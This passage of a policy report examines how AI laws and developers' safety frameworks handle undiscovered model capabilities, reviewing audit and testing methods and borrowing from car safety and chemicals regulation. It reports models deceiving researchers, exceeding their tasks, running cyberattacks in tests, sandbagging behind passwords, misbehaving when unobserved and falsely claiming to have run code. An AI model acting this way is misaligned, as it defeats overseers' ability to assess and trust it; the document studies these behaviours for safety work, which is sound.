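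Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks". "Possible" is broad, but the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the Code reproduces, limits it to risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Since the definition lists reach as an alternative to these effects, a risk from a model with a billion users might qualify through reach alone, even if nobody foresaw the particular effect. It is unclear whether a court would accept this reading, and even if it did, a developer could not assess an effect it had not thought of.

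Article 9 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and evaluate any other risks that show up in the data they collect after the sale. So the EU's legislators expected that some risks would not be foreseen, but Article 9 addresses those only once the product is in use.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. If a thief closely directed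 a model while it broke a bank's encryption, the loss might not count, however large or foreseeable, because a human was overseeing the model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

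| Law | Risks that the developer has to deal with | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Possible systemic risks, as Article 3(65) defines them | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and others that emerge after sale | Not yet applicable; the EU agreed in 2026 to delay it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses |
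| California, SB 53 | Foreseeable and material risks of listed catastrophes | In force since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Signed, but applies only from January 2027 |

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

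The document that deals most directly with unforeseen risks is the AI Risk Management Framework, which has no legal force. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2023 as a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. It recommends that they have staff and procedures to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", and that they document the risks they cannot measure. It also recommends that they follow set procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified", and that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. NIST thus assumes that an organisation's list of risks will be incomplete, but the framework does not specify how to search for the missing ones or how much searching is enough.

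California's SB 53 could give NIST's guidance some legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they take account of national standards, and do what the framework promises. The state's attorney general could therefore fine a developer for ignoring NIST's provisions on unknown risks, but only if the developer had written them into its framework as firm commitments.

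### What companies promise to look for

By that test, companies have committed to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of all 12 companies that had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

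Every company scored between 0 and 10% on identifying unknown risks, where 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No framework described a process for finding a category of risk not already on the company's list. Nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four areas, typically some of the four that the EU's Code requires, and most did not explain why they left out the others.

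Companies did slightly better on risks that emerge after release. Meta scored 75% for explaining how it would add a newly discovered risk to its assessments. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a harmful scenario from beginning to end, so the company could miss a capability that lets a model carry out most of an attack with a human doing the rest.

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' frameworks, not their practices. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave it no credit because they looked only at its framework. They also note that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and that they deliberately set a high standard. Still, strict marking does not explain the result on unknown risks very well, because they gave Anthropic 100% for specifying how often it tests its models and OpenAI 90% for its elicitation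 methods. They marked all 12 companies close to zero on unknown risks because the frameworks contained almost nothing on the subject.

### OpenAI's five criteria

This gap exists partly because companies choose which risks to track using criteria that an unknown risk cannot meet. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta are unusual in publishing such criteria. Under its framework, OpenAI applies its full process of thresholds and safeguards only to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

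A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, and measurable if the company can build or adopt a test that tracks the capability. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm is net new if people could not already cause it at that scale and cost with existing tools. It is instantaneous if people feel it at once, and irremediable if nobody can put it right afterwards.

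A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. If nobody has thought of a capability, nobody can explain how it could lead to harm, so it fails on plausibility. Nobody will have written a test for it either, so it also fails on measurability. The other three criteria, whether the harm would be severe, new or irreversible, can't be applied because there is no harm to describe. The capability might easily meet all five criteria once someone discovers it, but OpenAI uses them to decide what to prepare for before that discovery.

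The requirement that a risk be measurable can also exclude a danger that people have already imagined. In early 2026, any computer security expert could have told OpenAI that a model able to break widely used ciphers would be a disaster, but the danger would have been hard to track without a good test of cryptanalysis. The severity requirement excludes harms like unmasking forum users, which could ruin individual lives without killing thousands of people.

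Criteria like these make sense because a company can imagine far more dangers than it can test for, and a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI also keeps a second list, called research categories, for dangers that it is working to understand but that do not yet meet the criteria. This list makes the measurability requirement much less strict, but it has less effect on the plausibility requirement, because somebody still has to think of a danger before OpenAI can list it.

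### Changes in 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints about the company by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Two of them are that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risk, and that the company supplemented the policy with a second, weaker framework that has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

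A promise to stop is worth having, but it would rarely have applied to an undiscovered capability, because a developer has no reason to stop for a danger it doesn't know about. The risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months may matter more for this problem. Under earlier frameworks, developers mostly checked whether a model had crossed a named threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also makes claims about problems the company has not found. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its adversarially designed training processes, the particular training that the current models received and its tests of their behaviour. A separate claim covers unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as in the models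 that misbehaved only when they saw a trigger word.

Requiring a company to argue that its models contain no hidden problem is a real improvement, because the company then has to explain how hard it looked. In its report, Anthropic claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. It also lists the report's limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

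However, most of this argument concerns misalignment, which is a named category. The report's other core threats are the automation of AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticises the company for leaving cyberattacks out of the core threats. An unknown ability to break ciphers would therefore not fit easily into any of the three categories, unless the model used it against Anthropic's wishes.

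The August report also shows a company revising its risk assessment after incidents. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them as "very low". By August it had raised the rating to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents, in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks on real organisations during internal tests. NIST would want companies to update their assessments in this way, but this update came only after the attacks.

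In the same report, Anthropic announced new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds sometimes need changing, and Anthropic listed its changes openly. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies do not always do this. But a company that writes its own limits can also loosen them when a model gets close to them. OpenAI's framework and the older version of Anthropic's also allowed the company to consider its competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards were adequate. If every company did this, they could all end up with weaker safeguards that none of them had judged to be safe.

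### The case for relying on the developer

Supporters of such rules argue that a developer knows its model best. The developer sees how the model behaves during training, can test it without safeguards and can pay for large amounts of computation. It can also add a new test within days, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 even though its framework did not require it to. A law with a fixed list of dangers and thresholds might not have required it either.

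In a second example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own safety tests. The company had planned to release the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

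OpenAI seems to have learned something since its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. This time it gave up a major product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results, and the delay presumably cost it money. Requiring developers to identify risks would have little point if they always ignored bad results, and this case is good evidence that they don't.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence about undiscovered capabilities. AI companies had worried for years about models that deceive people or exceed their instructions, and OpenAI had tests for both. The company also had some commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that lies to its users and opens their apps without permission is a bad product. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that passed every test, while a few employees suspected it could do something nobody had measured. GPT-4o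 was roughly such a case, and OpenAI released it. Public examples are also biased, because cancelled releases make the news, while nobody can report on a capability that no one has found.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

The evaluation group METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk in 2026, and its reviews give some idea of how far a developer's own assessment can be trusted. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

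In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe this review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

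The argument that risk is low because a model cannot do very much depends on knowing what the model can do, and a developer's tests give only a lower bound on that. An undiscovered capability would weaken the part of the case that Jurkovic and colleagues found most convincing. Anthropic also lists stronger covert capabilities as a limitation of its argument, so the two sides agree on this point.

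For its November review, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had described as a doubling of the pace of progress from the pace before AI began to speed up the work. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August that it had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident in this assessment. Five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic told US financial regulators in a filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

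The two sides could not agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though the capability was named, the threshold was numerical, and both sides had a lot of data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not ready for the role many people want outside auditors to play. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has simply learned to pass them. Companies also rarely make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could easily verify, so an auditor can say little more than whether the company's judgement seems reasonable.

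Better access would help with some of this, but the company's choice of subjects would still limit a review like METR's. METR assessed the argument in a section of Anthropic's report. If Anthropic had overlooked a danger altogether, the report would have had no section on it for METR to review.

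## Searching for capabilities nobody has named

Finding a danger that isn't on the developer's list requires exploring the model without a list. Researchers have several ways to do this, and they have tested how well some of them work by hiding something in a model and asking other people or models to find it.

### Open-ended red-teaming

The simplest method is to give people the model and let them try things. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this open-ended red-teaming should work. The company brings in people with the right expertise, both its own staff and outsiders, and gives them the model, time and money. They explore the model systematically, and anything that looks serious gets increasingly thorough rounds of review. The company then revises its risk assessment to include what they found.

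Campos and colleagues give long prompts as an example of what such testing might reveal. A model that can read very long documents can help with material it never learned in training, if the user pastes it in. An assessor of biological risk might miss this by asking only what the model learned in training.

It is hard to say how often this method works, because nobody knows how many hazards the testers missed. Testers also tend to try what they know about, so a team of virologists and hackers might never ask for an attack on a cipher. If they did, they might accept the model's answer that no easy attacks were left to find.

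### One model tests another

Automated capability discovery replaces the human testers with a language model. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces a system in which a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model. The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new kind of task and writes the code to run and score it. It discards proposals too similar to tasks already in the archive. The subject then attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails, and the cycle starts again.

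With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog". Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks they saw to be clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too high. Agreement was lowest on the very difficult tasks, which is unfortunate because dangerous capabilities are likely to be difficult ones.

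The search was also far from finished after 5,000 rounds, when about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it generated 2,873 new tasks. Many were stranger, such as inventing a language for a species that navigates by echo. The first list therefore partly reflected which tasks GPT-4o could generate, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models.

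Today's models would presumably invent much better tasks than these two, but this kind of search probably would not have revealed Mythos Preview's skill at cryptanalysis. The experiments did include a cryptography task, in which GPT-4o failed to make a cipher out of colour words. But the search makes only a few quick attempts at each task, whereas the attack on AES took days of work. At about $100,000 each, a thousand searches on that scale would cost $100 million. An automated search can cheaply try many kinds of task, but someone still has to decide which few deserve a serious attempt.

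### Audits of models with planted traits

To measure how well a search works, researchers need to know what there is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

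An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the questioned model to continue as plain text. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

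The investigator's success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of an earlier automated audit. The summaries helped it find excessive deference to users, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it explored less for itself, and it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60. A search can also turn up the evidence and still fail because nobody recognises what it means. In one case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

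A well-funded developer would probably achieve higher rates than these, because it could use a stronger investigator and let it work for much longer. In an earlier experiment with human auditors, three of four teams found the hidden objective. But the test was easier than real life in other ways. The investigator knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

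The hidden behaviours in AuditBench were mostly tendencies, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied hidden capabilities. One team prepared five models, some of which performed badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The others did not hide capabilities but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of working time to identify the underperforming models. It could write prompts, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than random guessing would on average.

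The training worked much better than this score suggests. A single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability. The team struggled because the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. But a developer that only wants to know what its model can do doesn't need to distinguish models that hide abilities from honest ones. Training on a different task did not bring out the hidden ability, which is a bigger obstacle for a search because the tester has to know which task to demonstrate. These models were also built to fool testers, whereas most undiscovered capabilities are not deliberately hidden.

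*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a hidden behaviour without having to guess what triggers it. The researchers made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, and five similar models without the hidden behaviour. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten standard prompting techniques. They then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small share of its parameters change. When that share was 5%, the models that already had the behaviour picked it up more strongly than the others.

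The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes produces false claims that it has run code, but earlier researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the behaviour reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the earlier search had not found.

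The tester still needs some behaviour in mind, although a rough idea may be enough. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation. Kane and colleagues could distinguish it from an ordinary model by using examples that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release models quickly. They have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

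A developer can also check what has changed since the last model, without needing a list of dangers. The simplest way is to have another language model compare the two models' behaviour and describe the systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of this approach did about as well as one that examines a model's internal activity.

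Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of models from different companies. They ran two models on the same text and trained a separate program to break down both models' activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a concept. The program reserved some features for each model and shared the rest. The researchers then examined the reserved features and turned them up or down to see how the model's answers changed. The program found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in one of Alibaba's models and one for American exceptionalism in one of Meta's, though nobody had told it to look for politics.

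In a simulation where the researchers knew the right answers, this design found more of the real differences than earlier designs did, but generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison might have caught the sycophantic update to GPT-4o before release, which is plausible but untested. A comparison also can't reveal a skill that both models have. If earlier models could already find serious software flaws without anyone knowing, comparing them with each other would not have helped much.

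OpenAI has tried a comparison based on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated auditor searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders counted the known kinds. After release, they compared their predictions with what happened in ChatGPT. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

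The method found the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in those releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers ran this test after the model's release, but they conclude that it would have caught the problem beforehand. This is encouraging, although it is only one case and the behaviour was fairly common.

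The results for known misbehaviour were mixed. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But it predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, its predictions for that model were no better than assuming nothing would change.

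Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real use.

This method is probably better at finding new habits than new capabilities. People ask a chatbot for things they think it can do, so the old conversations reflect the old model's abilities. Few people would have asked GPT-4o to break a digital signature scheme. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

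### What outside researchers need

Outsiders can bring expertise that a developer lacks, but what they can find depends on their access. In AuditBench, tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best tools that only used prompts, but the best prompting tool needed the model to continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. The experiments by Taylor and Kane and their colleagues suggest that permission to train the model matters more. Kane and colleagues note that companies could allow this through their existing fine-tuning services without handing over the model.

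Outsiders also lack recent records of how people use a model. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more. They are much weaker than predictions from the private data, but an outsider could use WildChat to compare models from several companies.

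Access for outside testers is of little use if the developer can hide the results. Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to interfere with the testers or suppress their findings.

### What a clean search can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and never sees a certain behaviour. If the behaviour has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is lower still for any larger *p*. The *rule of three* therefore gives 3/*n* as an upper bound on the behaviour's frequency, with 95% confidence.

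| Clean trials | Upper bound on frequency | Occurrences this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |

A capability that never appears in a thousand trials could still appear 30,000 times in ten million uses, and a popular chatbot has a billion users.

The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise the behaviour the first time it appeared. Williams and colleagues more cautiously assumed that their auditor would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was therefore about 0.003%, compared with the rule of three's bound of about 0.0004%. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably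 not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Estimating how much is left to find

Most searches do find something, and *Good–Turing estimation* uses the pattern of what they find to estimate how much they have missed. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. If a tester has seen *f*₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*.

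To see why, note that any trial, had it come last, would have been a surprise only if no other trial showed the same kind of behaviour. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* trials, so the chance that the next trial is a surprise should be about *f*₁/*n*. If a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees 12 kinds of behaviour exactly once, the next trial has about a 1.2% chance of showing something new, or about one surprise in 83 uses at first.

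The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that a sorting method makes the estimate too high if it separates paraphrases that mean the same thing. If six of the 12 kinds in the example turned out to be variants of more common ones, the estimate would drop to 0.6%. A company could also lower it to almost zero by filing every discovery under a broad heading such as "cyber".

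Testers also have to decide when to stop. A tester who checks the estimate after every trial and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that a tester can check as often as they like. The paper explains it with a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is now below some limit, say 1%. The gambler wins a little after each trial with no new failure and loses much more after a trial with one. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit while the chance is still above the limit. In that case, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so once the gambler has $20, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit.

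Li and colleagues tried this on 4,961 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which another model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At the start, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance had fallen below 10%, which is a lot of testing for a modest result. These were everyday coding failures in rather narrow categories, and broader categories would have given a lower figure.

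Both calculations fail if the tests don't resemble real use. Testing a model on a thousand homework questions reveals almost nothing about how it behaves when someone asks it to attack a cipher. Li and colleagues can correct for tests that include too many of certain tasks, if the tester knows by how much, but no correction can help with tasks that the tests leave out entirely. Criminals also look for the rare request that works and then repeat it, rather than using a model at random. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) gives an example from wearable motion trackers, where the share of situations with too little data grew sharply once the researchers defined the situations more realistically.

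Neither calculation puts an upper bound on how harmful an undiscovered behaviour could be. The 12 kinds of behaviour that a tester has seen once might all be odd turns of phrase, and the thirteenth might be the ability to break a bank's encryption. As Li and colleagues point out, sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### What regulators could borrow from car safety

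Carmakers have a similar problem with driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with accidents in which no part of the car breaks. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for something harmless.

Under the standard, engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the design or restrict where the system may operate. Another explicit goal of the standard is to shrink the set of *unknown* hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Engineers search for these with road tests, randomised simulations and other methods, and decide beforehand how much testing is enough. Once they find a hazardous scenario, they can deal with it like the other known ones. They keep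 watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

An AI regulator could borrow this goal and require a search that does not start from a list of risks, unlike the open-ended testing in the EU's Code of Practice. It could set a minimum amount of expert time and computation, and reserve part of it for a few long attempts at hard problems, because short ones would miss skills like cryptanalysis. It could also require several methods, since different investigators and scientist models find different things. At least one method should involve training the model, and some of the testers should come from outside the company.

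The developer would then report its discovery rate (the Good–Turing estimate), the number of trials and the kinds of behaviour it found. The regulator would have to control how the developer chooses its tests and sorts the results. Otherwise, a developer with an estimate of 1.2% after 1,000 trials could ask the model another 1,000 questions about the weather and report 0.6%. The developer would also need to set a stopping rule before the search begins, such as continuing until the bound from Li and colleagues' method falls below a certain level. A serious discovery could automatically extend the search.

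A regulator would have to avoid treating a long list of discovered capabilities as a sign of a bad model. The list may be long because the developer looked hard, and punishing the developer for it would bring back the incentive to look less.

The comparison with cars has an important weakness, because a car has a definite job and engineers can at least describe the roads and weather it will meet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that risk management normally begins by defining a system's purpose, boundaries and likely users, and that most AI standards of this kind date from before general-purpose models. A discovery rate is meaningful only for a particular range of uses, such as coding sessions in a given month. A regulator could ask for separate rates for coding, medical questions and scientific research, but nobody can calculate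 one for a use that people have not thought of yet.

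## How chemicals law makes the producer supply the evidence

A regulator that wants companies to look for unknown dangers needs the power to demand tests before anyone has evidence of harm. For forty years the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly lacked that power over industrial chemicals. The EU designed REACH largely to avoid the same problem.

### The trap in the American law of 1976

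Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act five years after a White House advisory council warned against using the general population as a laboratory to find out which chemicals are harmful. The act's preamble made manufacturers responsible for developing safety data, but its other provisions made that responsibility very hard to enforce.

To order tests on a chemical already on the market, the EPA generally had to find that it "may present an unreasonable risk" or that people were extensively exposed to it. The agency had to be ready to defend that finding in court with substantial evidence. Officials who suspected that a solvent damaged the liver needed toxicity data to justify a test, but they usually had no such data without the test. Applegate (2008), in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*, calls this a regulatory Catch-22.

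A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA before making it and hand over any safety information it already had, but it did not have to produce more. In 1983 a congressional research office found that about half of these notices contained no toxicity information. The EPA had a limited time to object, and if it wanted more data it had to show why.

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on selling them untested. Over three decades, the agency required tests on only about 200 existing chemicals. Adelman (2010), in *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation*, reports that the EPA banned or restricted just five of the original 62,000 in 33 years. It also reviewed more than 45,000 newer chemicals, most of which came with little or no safety data, and took some action on about 3,800. Companies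 withdrew about 1,700 of those, so the reviews had some effect.

These figures make the law look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the chemicals on the EPA's list hardly matter to a regulator and companies supplied some data voluntarily. But the gaps extended to the most widely used chemicals. Applegate cites a 1998 EPA study of chemicals made or imported in high volumes. A full set of basic toxicity data was publicly available for only 7% of them, and no such data was available for 43%.

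Even good evidence of harm was not always enough for the EPA to restrict a chemical. The agency spent a decade preparing restrictions on asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned them in 1991. TSCA required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would deal with a risk, and the court concluded that a stricter measure needed stronger proof. According to Applegate, mandatory restrictions then came to a complete halt.

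### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress rewrote much of TSCA in the Lautenberg Act. The EPA can now order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical or assess an existing one. It no longer has to find first that the chemical may be dangerous, which removes most of the Catch-22. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

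A company now can't start making a new chemical until the EPA has reached a finding on its risks. If the agency has too little information to judge, it has to restrict or prohibit the chemical as far as necessary to protect people, so missing data counts against the company. But new chemicals still don't have to go through a standard set of tests. A chemical already in use stays on the market unless the EPA finds that its risk is unreasonable, and the agency can assess only a few at a time. Tens of thousands are in use, and the amended law required the EPA to have at least 20 assessments of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019.

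### What REACH requires at each volume

European law had a similar weakness before REACH. Authorities had to make the case for restricting a chemical, and a company could keep selling it by delaying the process. In 2001 the European Commission estimated that little or no information was available on about 30,000 older chemicals on the EU market.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of REACH, covers both old and new chemicals. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars anyone from making a substance in the EU or selling it there without the registration the law requires. A company must register each substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register older substances, with the earliest deadline for the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous chemicals. The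 law exempts some groups, including polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, but companies generally have to register the chemicals used to make them.

The registration dossier must include information on a series of endpoints. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) defines these as specific effects on health or the environment, such as skin corrosion or short-term toxicity to fish. The list grows with the volume of the substance, because the legislators treated volume as a rough indication of how much of it might reach people and the environment.

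| Tonnes a year, per company | Main additions to the dossier | What the company must submit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, damage to bacterial genes, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae | Results |
| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report | Results and the report |
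| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn animals, long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas | Testing proposals |
| 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and unborn animals, in some cases a cancer study | Testing proposals |

A company can sometimes use existing studies, computer models or data on a chemically similar substance instead of running new tests. It can also omit some tests if it shows that people will hardly be exposed. REACH allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort.

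### One substance, from 5 tonnes to 1,500

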